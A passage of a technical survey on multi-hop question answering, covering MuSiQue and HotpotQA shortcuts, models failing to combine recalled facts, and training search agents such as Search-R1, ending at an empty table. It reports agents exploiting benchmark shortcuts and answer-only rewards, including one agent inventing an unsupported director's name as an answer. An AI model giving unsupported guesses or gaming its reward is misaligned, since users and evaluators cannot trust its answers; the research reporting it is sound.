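After training on 20,000 questions from each dataset, a model that reads only one paragraph scored an F1 of 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. The researchers also rebuilt MuSiQue without some of its safeguards. The table compares the one-paragraph model with a model that reads all the supplied paragraphs together.

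| Version of MuSiQue | One paragraph (F1) | All paragraphs (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 32.0 | 42.3 |
| Distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| No filter for dependence | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| Random division into training and test sets | 85.1 | 87.3 |

Splitting the questions randomly between training and testing weakened the benchmark most, because the same sub-questions and answers can then appear in both. With that split, a model that saw the paragraphs but not the question scored 69.5. Without the dependence filter, reading all the paragraphs raised the score by only 1.4 points over reading one.

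Even the published version can be partly solved with shortcuts. A model trained specifically for the disconnected-reasoning test scored 37.8 on MuSiQue, about four-fifths of the 47.3 that the same type of model scored with the full context. On HotpotQA, the disconnected-reasoning score was 68.8. The test is easier to pass on longer questions because success on any split counts.

At the time, crowd workers had an F1 of 78.0 on a sample of 125 MuSiQue questions, 28 points above the best model. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the gap was only 3 points. The gap on MuSiQue has since closed, at least when a system receives the paragraphs. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max correctly answered an average of 87.4% of 790 MuSiQue questions.

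They then removed the evidence for one step at a time and asked the same questions again. Among questions that a model had first answered correctly, it got only 27.4% wrong after the removal, compared with 16.6% for HotpotQA. Removing a similar amount of irrelevant text barely changed accuracy.

Memory probably explains much of this. Current models can answer few MuSiQue questions entirely from memory, but they can make up for a missing paragraph by recalling a single fact, such as where Belfast is. Tao and colleagues rebuilt the 790 questions with invented names and added complete chains of false leads that ended in other answers. Removing the evidence for one step then caused failure 94.4% of the time, while the three models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the questions with all the text in place. MuSiQue's chains therefore show the steps a question was meant to require more reliably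 than the steps a current model takes.

### Asking the question and its parts

MuSiQue's main advantage is that every multi-hop question comes with the single-hop questions it was built from, which serve as controls. These rely on the same facts and paragraphs as the full question, whereas Natural Questions and HotpotQA differ in much more than the number of hops.

The last sub-question has the same reference answer as the full question. If an agent writes "British pound" for "pound sterling", exact match rejects the answer to both, so strict marking is less likely to create a false difference between them. The composition failure rate also leaves out many questions with a wrong reference answer, because it counts only questions whose sub-questions were all marked correct, and an agent that gives the true answer is marked wrong on the last one.

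The sub-questions don't perfectly match the multi-hop questions, because different people wrote them. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) found that 2,304 of the 6,404 sub-questions in the usual test set are shorthand, such as "Green ≫ performer". They had a language model rewrite these as ordinary questions, since an agent may fail on one because of its form. Anyone who compares performance on the sub-questions and the multi-hop questions should do the same.

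Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, used MuSiQue's pairing of multi-hop questions with their single-hop parts to train models without reference answers for the multi-hop questions. They first trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on single-hop questions. Each model then answered the parts of a multi-hop question in order, with each answer inserted into the next part. It then trained on the full question, with its final answer as the label. As a control, the models trained on their own direct answers to the same full questions.

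Training on the step-by-step answers improved all three models, while training on the direct answers produced little progress. Accuracy on four-hop questions rose even while the models were training only on two- and three-hop ones. When given a whole question, the models evidently failed to use some of their ability to answer its parts. But many failures came from wrong answers to the parts. In the first round, which used two-hop questions, 65% of the largest model's step-by-step labels were correct, compared with only 45% of the smallest model's.

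Asking an agent the single-hop questions separately is a better way to find the step that failed than reading its transcript. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, planted a search error at a chosen step of three-hop MuSiQue questions and let the agent continue. When the error was at the second or third step and the final answer was wrong, a model judge given the transcript and the right answer identified the planted step in fewer than half of the cases. The samples were small, with 36 failures for the second step and 21 for the third.

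### Awkward wording and doubtful answers

Joining questions by rule produces some that nobody would ask. One question, about the number of Germans in Brazil, refers to Brazil as "the colonial holding in Aruba's continent that was governed by Prazeres's country". The phrase is hard to read, but it lists the steps, so an agent can turn each part into a search.

The reference answer to that question is 5 million, which must count Brazilians of German descent, since far fewer German citizens live in Brazil. Estimates of how many descendants there are vary widely, and an agent that finds a different figure will be marked wrong. Other answers are probably out of date, because the source datasets appeared between 2016 and 2020.

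Some questions became ambiguous only when researchers started using them to test search agents. "Who is the performer of Green?" has a clear answer if only one of 20 paragraphs describes an album called *Green*. The reference answer is Steve Hillage, but R.E.M. also released an album with that title, so an agent that searches all of Wikipedia can't tell which one the question refers to.

Mo and colleagues provide the best recent estimate of how often a paragraph fails to support its sub-question. They used a model to check whether the retrieved text contained the fact needed at each step. In 3,275 cases the search had found the reference paragraph, but the model still classified the sub-question as unanswerable in 18.3% of them. This figure is probably too high, because when people checked a sample of 200 of the model's judgements, they disagreed with 16, and in 12 of those they thought the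 text was sufficient. The figure also doesn't measure how many answers were wrong, since an unsupported answer can be true.

Human scores suggest that MuSiQue's reference answers are a little worse than HotpotQA's. When Trivedi and colleagues took whichever of three workers' answers was closest to the reference, the F1 was 88.6 on MuSiQue and 91.8 on HotpotQA. But those workers had the 20 paragraphs, so the comparison doesn't capture the ambiguity that search agents face.

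### Scores by number of hops

MuSiQue has questions of two, three and four hops, so it can show how quickly a system's score falls as chains get longer. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) reports results on 1,000 questions for ExecutionRAG, a retrieval system, run with the language model GPT-4o-mini. The table compares them with results for the best model from 2021, which received the paragraphs and answered one sub-question at a time. The last row gives the scores expected if each step succeeded independently 76% of the time.

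| System and measure | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2021 model, token F1 | 57.9 | 47.9 | 28.1 |
| ExecutionRAG, answer contains the reference (%) | 57.7 | 44.0 | 31.9 |
| ExecutionRAG, model judge (%) | 56.8 | 50.6 | 28.9 |
| Independent steps at 76% (%) | 57.8 | 43.9 | 33.4 |

ExecutionRAG's string-matching scores decline almost exactly as they would if each step succeeded or failed independently, so these figures can be explained without assuming that long chains add extra difficulty. The model judge's scores decline less regularly, but its four-hop score is based on only 166 questions and has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

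If a system's score falls as the number of hops increases, that is at least a sign that it is attempting the steps. Another 2021 model, which read all the paragraphs together and answered directly, scored about 42 regardless of the number of hops. A system that skips to the last step would also show no decline.

Questions with more hops may also be less clear. *MARCH* (2025) compared 1,000 MuSiQue training questions that several language models agreed were ambiguous with 1,000 that they agreed were clear. The ambiguous questions averaged 2.44 hops, compared with 2.07 for the clear ones. Part of the drop in scores from two-hop to four-hop questions may come from this ambiguity, which is another reason to also ask the single-hop questions that make up each one.

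*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) examines the mistakes of a small search agent with 7 billion parameters. The agent answered 30.4% of 500 MuSiQue questions correctly by exact match. The researchers read 100 of its wrong answers, of which 45 were to two-hop questions, 35 to three-hop and 20 to four-hop. Given the mix of questions in the dataset, these counts imply that the agent got roughly 40% of two-hop questions right, 20% of three-hop and 10% of four-hop.

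The agent had the right facts and still gave a wrong answer in only 19 of the 100 cases. Twelve of these were errors in multi-hop reasoning, which were no more common on four-hop questions (2 of 20) than on two-hop ones (6 of 45). Badly worded searches caused another 14 errors, concentrated in the longer chains, where each search depends on what the agent found before. Some of the reasoning errors are debatable. For example, one question asked what language is spoken in a certain country, and the agent gave the colonial-era language instead of the current official one.

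## Two-hop questions answered from memory, without search

A search agent may get a two-hop question wrong because it never found one of the facts. To test whether a model can combine facts, researchers therefore turn off search and count how often it gets the full question wrong despite answering both sub-questions correctly. In most of these experiments, the model has to answer without writing any reasoning first.

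Press and colleagues ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-3 models in 2022. The questions were about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and the models often failed to combine two facts that they could recall separately (Khandelwal and Pavlick, *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, 2025). Press and colleagues named this result the compositionality gap. The gap persisted in models of up to 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, 2026).

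### Two ways to count the failures

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, found that composition failures made up as much as 18% of the two-hop questions that the model got wrong. This figure can't be compared directly with the 40% or more in other papers, because the composition failure rate is a share of the questions whose sub-questions the model got right.

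Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested two models closed-book on MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops. The first three columns of figures give their counts for two-hop questions, and the last two give rates calculated from those counts.

| Model | Sub-questions right, full question right | Sub-questions right, full question wrong | Full question and a sub-question wrong | Failures as share of questions with all sub-questions right | Failures as share of all wrong answers |
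|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (2021) | 233 | 298 | 562 | 56% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 609 | 420 | 301 | 41% | 58% |

Llama 3 is better than GPT-J at combining facts it can recall, but it looks worse in the last column because it also recalls more single facts. Missing facts therefore explain fewer of its errors, and failures to combine facts make up a larger share.

### Recent measurements

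*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tests small models on 20 two-hop chains, such as one from Hamlet to Denmark to Copenhagen. Qwen3-1.7B answered both sub-questions correctly for every chain, but only 12 of the 20 full questions. That is a composition failure rate of 40%, though with so few chains the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 61%. With a second phrasing, it answered 14 correctly. Two other small models, from Meta and Google, answered nearly all the single-fact questions correctly, but only 12 and 11 of the full questions, respectively.

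The models' typical error was to answer with the bridge entity, for example "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. They had evidently completed only the first step.

Khandelwal and Pavlick built 18 two-step tasks from pairs of simpler ones, including arithmetic and translation as well as recall of facts. Each prompt listed ten inputs with their outputs, such as book titles with their authors' birth years, and then gave a new input. Depending on the task, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters failed between 20% and 100% of the cases in which it could do both steps separately.

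They then compared many models on four of the tasks, using 100 examples of each. Llama 3's failure rate fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, but did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion. The rate was 49% for GPT-4o and 41% for DeepSeek-V3. Only two of the four tasks are two-hop questions about facts. Another asks for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, and exact-match scoring probably inflates its failure rate because many words have more than one opposite.

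### Why a model that knows both facts can fail

The gap may arise because a language model passes text through a fixed sequence of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier ones have computed. If the layers that can recall Denmark's capital come before the layer where the model works out that Hamlet's country is Denmark, the model can't use them to answer the question. Studies that Liu and colleagues review support this explanation. When researchers copied a model's internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that it went through the layers in between again, the model answered more multi-hop questions correctly.

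In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer network from scratch on invented symbols, which let them control which facts appeared in two-hop training questions and which appeared only alone. After long training, the network could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions, even if the first had appeared only alone. If the second fact had appeared only alone, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long the training lasted.

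The researchers traced this to differences in what the lower and upper layers had learned. The network had usually identified the bridge entity by layer 5. When it learned a fact in isolation, its lower layers already found the answer, so the upper layers learned only to pass that answer on, not to look up the next fact from a bridge entity. When the researchers made the network run the same layers twice, the bridge entity could go through the lower layers again, and the network succeeded on every type of two-hop question.

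A second explanation is that a model often gets a two-hop question right because it has seen the combined fact in training. For example, it may have read the birth year of a film's director, so it can answer without knowing who the director was. Karmim and colleagues tested this with biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Only some of these people also appeared in text that combined two facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend.

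Small GPT-2 models trained from scratch without combined text answered 97% of single-hop questions correctly but only about 1% of two-hop questions. The best mixture of combined text raised two-hop accuracy to 76% on questions about people who appeared in that text, even though the later question-answering training left these people out. Two-hop accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone else, and three-hop accuracy did not improve for anyone.

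Combined text that gave both the friend's name and the friend's birthday did not help by itself, but combined text that left out the name raised accuracy to between 54% and 71%. The models had apparently learned a direct link from the person to the birthday. This does not show that every correct two-hop answer is memorized, because Zhang and colleagues' network succeeded on combinations it had never seen.

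*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested larger models and found a result between these. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts they had just learned, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Zhang and colleagues' account would explain this if the real fact came second, because many real facts have probably appeared in the training data as the second step of other inferences.

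### Evidence against a fixed order of steps

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the bridge entity inside Llama 3 by converting the model's internal state at each layer into the words it most resembled. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite appeared before the translation. The director was not detectable, however, when the model gave the birth year of a film's director. About 82% of examples clearly fit one of these two patterns. Accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate result appeared, so both methods can give correct answers.

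Liu and colleagues found a different problem with the layer-by-layer account. They copied the model's internal states into a second prompt that made it describe their contents, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity appeared. On four-hop questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer appeared on average at layer 4.2, at the last word of the question. The first bridge entity appeared later, at layer 5.6, at the word naming the question's subject. If the model worked through the steps in order, the bridge entity would appear before the answer.

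On two-hop questions, the bridge and the answer appeared in the expected order, at layers 4.6 and 10.1. The simple account may therefore be roughly right for two hops and wrong for longer chains. Liu and colleagues suggest that the question's wording activates likely answers early, before the model has worked out the steps. Disturbing the early layers at the end of the question had a large effect on the answer in GPT-J. The effect was much smaller in Llama 3, so a stronger model seems to depend less on these early guesses.

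### Larger recent models

Most of these experiments used small or old models. Greenblatt (2026) tested more capable ones in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, requiring immediate answers to questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" Few documents are likely to combine the facts needed to answer such a question, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

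GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 17% and Gemini 3 Pro 46%. Opus 4's score rose to 31% and Gemini 3 Pro's to 60% when Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the model more text to process before answering but no new information. All models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and estimated a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning had substantially inflated its score.

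If Gemini 3 Pro knows nearly all the single facts, as Claude Opus 4.5 does, it still fails about 40% of the questions that combine them. This failure rate is no lower than Yavuz's figure for a tiny model, but Greenblatt's questions are much less natural than ones about the capital of Hamlet's country. Models have improved greatly on Greenblatt's questions since GPT-4, and those released after Gemini 3 Pro may well have a smaller gap between knowing facts and combining them.

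Greenblatt also found that recalling two facts is much easier than using one to find the other. Gemini 3 Pro could add two recalled numbers, such as the ages at which people died or the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, with 89% accuracy. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, accuracy fell to 36%. For Opus 4.5, it fell from 86% to 7%. The addition resembles a comparison question, but the model needs the sum before it can name the element.

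### What writing down the bridge changes

Once a model writes "Denmark", the word becomes part of its input and passes through every layer from the beginning. The second step is then an ordinary single-hop question about Denmark, so it no longer matters how late the model found the name. When Greenblatt let Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning, it answered 96.8% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 99.7% for the single facts. Without written reasoning, it had answered fewer of the two-hop questions correctly than Opus 4, which scored 31%.

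Khandelwal and Pavlick also found lower failure rates in models that reason in writing before they answer. The rate was 18% for o4-mini, which reasons this way, and 49% for GPT-4o, which does not. The difference between DeepSeek's two models was smaller, 31% with reasoning and 41% without. These models also differ in other ways, and the limit of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) may have cut some of the reasoning short.

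A search agent also usually writes the bridge entity in its next query, and the passage it retrieves supplies the second fact, so the model does not have to recall it. Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly without written steps when Greenblatt put tables of the necessary facts in the prompt and repeated them. A large closed-book gap therefore does not predict a large gap for an agent, and an agent whose model has a small closed-book gap can still fail by searching badly or stopping too soon.

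Written steps don't help if the model chooses the wrong ones. Meng and colleagues gave Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, HotpotQA questions together with the two documents needed to answer them, sometimes in different languages. This tests reading, and the researchers had removed questions that a model could answer without one of the documents. Asking the model to think step by step fixed only some of the composition failures. Giving it the sub-questions raised token F1 on those failures from 7 to 40 out of 100. Some of that rise was to be expected, because the researchers had selected questions the model got wrong, but the sub-questions also improved its score on the full set.

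The same experiment shows why a wrong sub-answer is not proof of a shortcut. Among the full questions the model answered correctly, it got the first sub-question wrong but the second right in 33% of cases when the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language. The figure was 12% for English questions with foreign-language documents and 7% when everything was in English. Yet the first document contributed to these answers, and adding documents on similar topics made the model do worse. The model seems to have used the first document without being able to name the bridge entity when asked.

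### Real names and invented ones

Memory can also inflate an agent's score, as it does on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. To measure this, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, built two versions of an encyclopedia by having language models write more than 6,000 articles from connected facts in Wikidata. One version uses the real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The dates also change, but the links between facts stay the same.

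The researchers wrote 1,200 matching questions for each version, all with two to four sub-questions. One asks in what year the screenwriter of "The City on the Edge of Forever" received a nomination for the Hugo Award for Best Short Story. With real names, a model may remember that the screenwriter was Harlan Ellison, but with invented names it has to find the screenwriter in the articles. The difference between the two scores measures how much the model gains from what it already knows.

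Without search, the models had a token F1 of about 20 on questions with real names and almost zero on questions with invented ones. A single search raised both scores but widened the gap between them, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. One likely reason is that when the search misses an article, the models can fill in the missing facts from memory only if the names are real.

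Alternating searches with written reasoning (the IRCoT method) helped more with invented names than with real ones. Compared with the closed-book test, the gap between the two shrank by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini, to roughly 15 points, and by 10.3 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, to roughly 10. When Gu and colleagues supplied all the needed articles along with some irrelevant ones, the gap disappeared, and some models did slightly better with invented names.

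The remaining difference therefore comes mainly from finding the articles. The search engine found fewer of the right ones in the invented encyclopedia, even though the text was otherwise the same. It used GPT-5-mini to index the articles, so the model's memory of the real names may have helped the search. When agents are compared on Wikipedia questions, their scores can include help from memory in both the search and the answer.

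Gu and colleagues saw models use their memory in a second task, where an agent had to get from one article to another by following links. In 48% of its steps in the real version, GPT-5-mini's written reasoning mentioned something it had not yet read. Letting it read the articles as well as the links reduced this to 35%. The same change reduced the share for Gemini 2.0 Flash from 60% to 15%.

### Training an agent in a fictional world

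If memory helps an agent answer questions about real facts, training on those questions may teach it to rely on memory. Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, trained agents on questions about invented people. A program generated the people, their family ties and friendships, and a short article about each. It also generated about 55,000 questions of up to seven hops, such as who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent. The agents had to search the articles, and their reward was the token F1 of their final answers.

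The training also improved performance on questions about real facts. For the smallest Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, token F1 rose from 40.1 to 60.9 on HotpotQA and from 21.9 to 39.4 on MuSiQue. The agents searched only the paragraphs that came with each dataset, which is easier than searching all of Wikipedia. Some of the gain probably came from learning how to issue searches and give short answers, but the two Qwen models also learned to search more often when a question had more hops.

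After training on real questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the same 3-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 on the older datasets HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, compared with 52.2 after training on fictional data. But on SynthWorlds, training on real questions increased the model's advantage with real names from 8 points to 11, while training on fictional data removed it. The table shows the token F1 of all four models on the two versions of SynthWorlds before and after training on fictional data.

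| Model | Real names, before | Invented names, before | Difference | Real names, after | Invented names, after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7 | 9.9 | 7.8 | 34.6 | 34.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6 | 15.6 | 8.0 | 39.1 | 40.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 30.8 | 27.0 | 3.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.3 | 10.3 | 7.0 | 26.7 | 18.3 | 8.4 |

The difference disappeared only for the Qwen models. It barely changed for Llama and rose slightly for Phi, but each score has a standard error of 0.7 to 2.1 points, so both changes could be noise. All four models still improved on questions about invented names, which they could not have done by recalling facts.

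Fictional questions can have shortcuts too. Kabra and colleagues made another set of questions by adding descriptions to the people in each chain, such as a friend whose hobby is reading. Agents trained on it learned to paste the whole question into a single search, because a rare hobby often brought up the right article. They stopped dividing questions into steps and did worse on real questions than agents trained on the plain chains.

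## Search-R1: one agent on seven datasets

Kabra and colleagues trained agents to search by giving them questions about invented people and scoring only their final answers. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained agents in much the same way, but on real questions. They tested these agents on all seven standard datasets, alongside plain RAG with the same search engine. Two of the agents have similar averages but improved on different kinds of question, which shows why researchers report single-hop and multi-hop scores separately.

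### How the agent searches

Like the ReSearch agent, a Search-R1 agent writes one continuous text. It puts its reasoning between "think" tags, its queries between "search" tags and its final answer between "answer" tags. After each query, a program adds the three best-matching passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia between "information" tags. If the agent writes neither a query nor an answer, the program adds an instruction to rethink.

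The instructions explain the tags and allow any number of searches, although the program sets a limit of four actions. They don't tell the model to split a question into steps or look for a bridge entity. Jin and colleagues left out such advice so they could see which behaviors the training produced.

In one example from the Search-R1 paper, the task is to name the city and state where the singer behind a perfume called Curious was born. An agent with 7 billion parameters searched for the perfume and found that the singer was Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It ran a third, unnecessary search before giving that answer. A model trained on the same data without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

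### Learning from the final answer

The starting Qwen2.5 models were bad at searching repeatedly. When Jin and colleagues used the Search-O1 method to instruct the 7B model to do so, without training it, it scored lower than plain RAG on both single-hop and multi-hop questions. They therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to high rewards.

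The reward was the exact-match score of the final answer, 1 or 0. A well-worded query earned nothing by itself, and neither did finding the right passage. Training maximized

average EM − β × KL(trained model, starting model).

The second term is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's word probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty was light, with β set to 0.001.

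The researchers tried two algorithms. Their default, PPO, trains a second model to predict the reward and then compares each result with the prediction. The other, GRPO, samples five attempts at the same question and gives each attempt the value

(its reward − the mean of the five rewards) / (the standard deviation of the five rewards).

If one attempt out of five is right, GRPO makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely, including any unnecessary searches. If all five are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. This is a particular problem for multi-hop questions. Kumar, Paul and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Search-GRT* that an untrained agent's first bad query often leads to more bad queries, so the whole attempt earns no reward.

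Both algorithms ignore the retrieved passages when updating the model, since the model did not write them. When Jin and colleagues included the passages in the updates, the 7B agent's average score over the seven datasets fell from 0.431 to 0.343.

A correct answer can score zero under an exact-match reward. One question asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, and the agent correctly answered "Weezer". The reference answer is the album's nickname, "The Blue Album", so the agent would have received no reward.

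The reward also does not depend on whether the passages support the answer. Another question asked who directed a film with Steve Cochran and the actor who played Sheriff Roy Coffee in the television series *Bonanza*. The agent's first search identified the second actor as Ray Teal. After two searches for a film with both men failed, the agent added the director Sam Peckinpah to its query, though no passage had mentioned him. It answered "Sam Peckinpah", but the correct answer was Louis King. A correct guess would have earned the full reward. In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) retrained Search-R1 and had a language model check its reasoning against the retrieved text. The reasoning lacked support in 16.0% of cases.

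The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so the agents trained on both single-hop and multi-hop questions. But an agent may not learn to take several steps from a question that looks multi-hop, because one search can be enough to answer it. One such question was whose death, dramatized in a stage play, helped end the death penalty in Australia. The agent searched for the whole question at once, found the article on Ronald Ryan, and answered correctly. The reward was the same as for the answer about Britney Spears's birthplace, which took two searches.

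### Scores by kind of question

The table gives mean exact-match scores for the three single-hop and four multi-hop datasets. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also learned to follow requests. Plain RAG always used the instruction-tuned model, so its scores are the same in both rows for each size.

| Starting model | Single-hop, plain RAG | Single-hop, Search-R1 | Multi-hop, plain RAG | Multi-hop, Search-R1 | All seven, Search-R1 |
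|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.426 | 0.476 | 0.152 | 0.174 | 0.303 |
| 3B instruction-tuned | 0.426 | 0.421 | 0.152 | 0.253 | 0.325 |
| 7B base | 0.442 | 0.525 | 0.200 | 0.361 | 0.431 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 0.442 | 0.467 | 0.200 | 0.325 | 0.385 |
| 14B base | 0.429 | 0.547 | 0.171 | 0.427 | 0.479 |
| 14B instruction-tuned | 0.429 | 0.509 | 0.171 | 0.376 | 0.433 |

The agent trained from the 7B base model beat plain RAG by 8 points on single-hop questions and by 16 points on multi-hop ones. If repeated searching helps, the gain should be larger on multi-hop questions, because plain RAG already makes the one search that a single-hop question needs.

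The two 3B agents have similar averages, 0.303 and 0.325, but they improved on different kinds of question. The agent trained from the base model gained 5 points over plain RAG on single-hop questions but only 2 on multi-hop ones. On MuSiQue it scored 0.049, compared with 0.047 for plain RAG, and on Bamboogle it got one more question right. The agent trained from the instruction-tuned model gained nothing on single-hop questions and 10 points on multi-hop ones. The first agent probably learned to search once and answer in the expected style, and the second to use one search result to plan the next search.

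Which of the two agents has the higher average depends on whether datasets or questions are weighted equally. Jin and colleagues weighted each dataset equally, so the multi-hop sets make up four-sevenths of the average. If each question counted equally, the base agent would lead by 38.6% to 37.7%, because the two largest single-hop sets contain about half of all the questions.

The 3B agents showed the same contrast when the researchers trained them with GRPO instead of PPO. The base agent again did better than the instruction-tuned one on single-hop questions (0.472 to 0.451) and worse on multi-hop ones (0.191 to 0.249). This contrast did not hold at 7B, where the base agent was better on both kinds of question with PPO and the instruction-tuned agent was better on both with GRPO.

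Separate scores are also useful for checking design choices. Jin and colleagues trained the 7B base agent with one, three or five passages per search. Going from three passages to five lowered the single-hop mean by less than a point but the multi-hop mean by 5 points. They suggested that the extra passages were often irrelevant. An agent that searches several times would collect more irrelevant text, which may be why the multi-hop scores fell more. Jin and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

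### What the gain over plain RAG measures

Comparing Search-R1 with plain RAG doesn't isolate the effect of repeated search, because the Search-R1 agent has also been trained. Training helps even without search. The 7B base model that Jin and colleagues trained without a search engine scored 0.224 on the multi-hop sets, while plain RAG scored 0.200 even though it had passages to read.

Search-R1 scored 18 points higher than that model on single-hop questions and 14 points higher on multi-hop ones. The larger gain on multi-hop questions therefore appears only in the comparison with plain RAG, because plain RAG already includes a first search. To measure the value of further searches, researchers would need to train an agent with the same reward but allow it only one search, and none of the baselines is such an agent. Salemi and colleagues avoided this problem by training neither plain RAG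 nor the search agent, and they still found that repeated search helped mainly on the multi-hop sets.

The choice of training questions matters too. The 7B base agent was trained on Natural Questions, which is single-hop, and HotpotQA, which is multi-hop, and it beat plain RAG by 13 points on both. On the five datasets it was not trained on, it gained more on multi-hop questions: 14 to 22 points on the three multi-hop sets, compared with 5 on TriviaQA and 7 on PopQA. Part of the gain on Natural Questions probably comes from learning how that dataset's reference answers are usually worded.

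The claim that the agent gained twice as much on multi-hop questions as on single-hop questions also depends on measuring the gains in percentage points. Plain RAG got 56% of single-hop questions wrong, and the agent removed 15% of those errors. Plain RAG got 80% of multi-hop questions wrong, and the agent removed 20% of those errors. The multi-hop gain is still larger by this measure, but not twice as large.

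Attributing the 16-point difference between the agent's single-hop and multi-hop means to the difficulty of reasoning in steps would be a worse mistake, because two single-hop datasets can differ by more than that, as they do in Salemi and colleagues' results. The agent scored 0.638 on TriviaQA and 0.457 on PopQA, whose questions cover more obscure subjects. Mallen and colleagues also built PopQA in 2022, so a few of its answers may be newer than the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that the agent searches.

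The type of answer also affects scores. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where guessing often works, the 7B model scored 0.250 without retrieval and 0.235 with plain RAG.

### How large a difference has to be

If a system gets a share p of n questions right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

The 7B base agent answered 54 of Bamboogle's 125 questions correctly, a score of 0.432 with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35 to 0.52. On HotpotQA, which has 7,405 questions, the margin of error is 1.1 percentage points either way.

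Including Bamboogle also makes the averages less precise, raising the margin of error on the agent's multi-hop mean from 0.7 points to 2.2. Removing it doesn't change the main results. The 7B base agent still gains 14 points over plain RAG on multi-hop questions, and the two 3B agents gain 3 and 7.

However, Bamboogle sometimes determines which model has the higher multi-hop mean. Jin and colleagues trained the same 3B base model with and without search. The model trained without search has a multi-hop mean of 0.187, and the search agent has 0.174. On the three larger sets alone, the agent's mean is higher, 0.202 to 0.175. Bamboogle reverses the order because the model without search got 28 of its questions right and the agent only 11. That difference is too large to be chance, but it comes from 17 questions and outweighs the results on more than 22,000 others in the mean.

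Training adds another source of error, because random choices during training can make the same method produce a better or worse agent. *Dr. Free* (2026), which presents another way to train search agents, reports three runs that differ only in their random seed. With a 3B model, the seven-dataset average was 0.371 with a standard deviation of 0.006, and the multi-hop scores varied most. Two single runs of the same method could therefore differ by 1.7 points. With a 7B model, the standard deviation was 0.001, though three runs are too few to estimate it well.

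Scores vary most on small tests. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three nearly identical training runs of an 8B agent on other kinds of task. On tests of 50 to 127 tasks, about the size of Bamboogle, scores varied by 2.7 to 5.3 points, mostly because the tests were small.

Results from different research groups vary even more. For the 3B base model, Jin and colleagues reported averages of 0.303 with PPO and 0.312 with GRPO. Kumar and colleagues got 0.318 when they reran the published code, and Huang and colleagues got 0.372 with a version labelled v0.3. A new method's apparent gain over Search-R1 can therefore differ by up to 7 points, depending on which of these figures its developers use.

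### A standard test for new agents

By 2026, testing on these seven datasets was common enough that Kumar and colleagues called it a convention. Many papers also copy the rest of Search-R1's design, including the training questions, the 2018 copy of Wikipedia and the three passages per search. Almost all of them train open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so they compare training methods and don't show how well the leading agents perform.

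In *R-Search*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same seven datasets as Search-R1, but their scores can't be compared directly with Search-R1's. They trained only on 2WikiMultihopQA and retrieved five passages per search. For HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, they also searched a separate collection of text made for each dataset.

The table shows four 2026 agents, all with 3B models, and how many points each gained over an earlier agent. AutoRefine is a 2025 successor to Search-R1 that summarizes the useful facts after each search.

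| Agent | Compared with | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Multi-hop without Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
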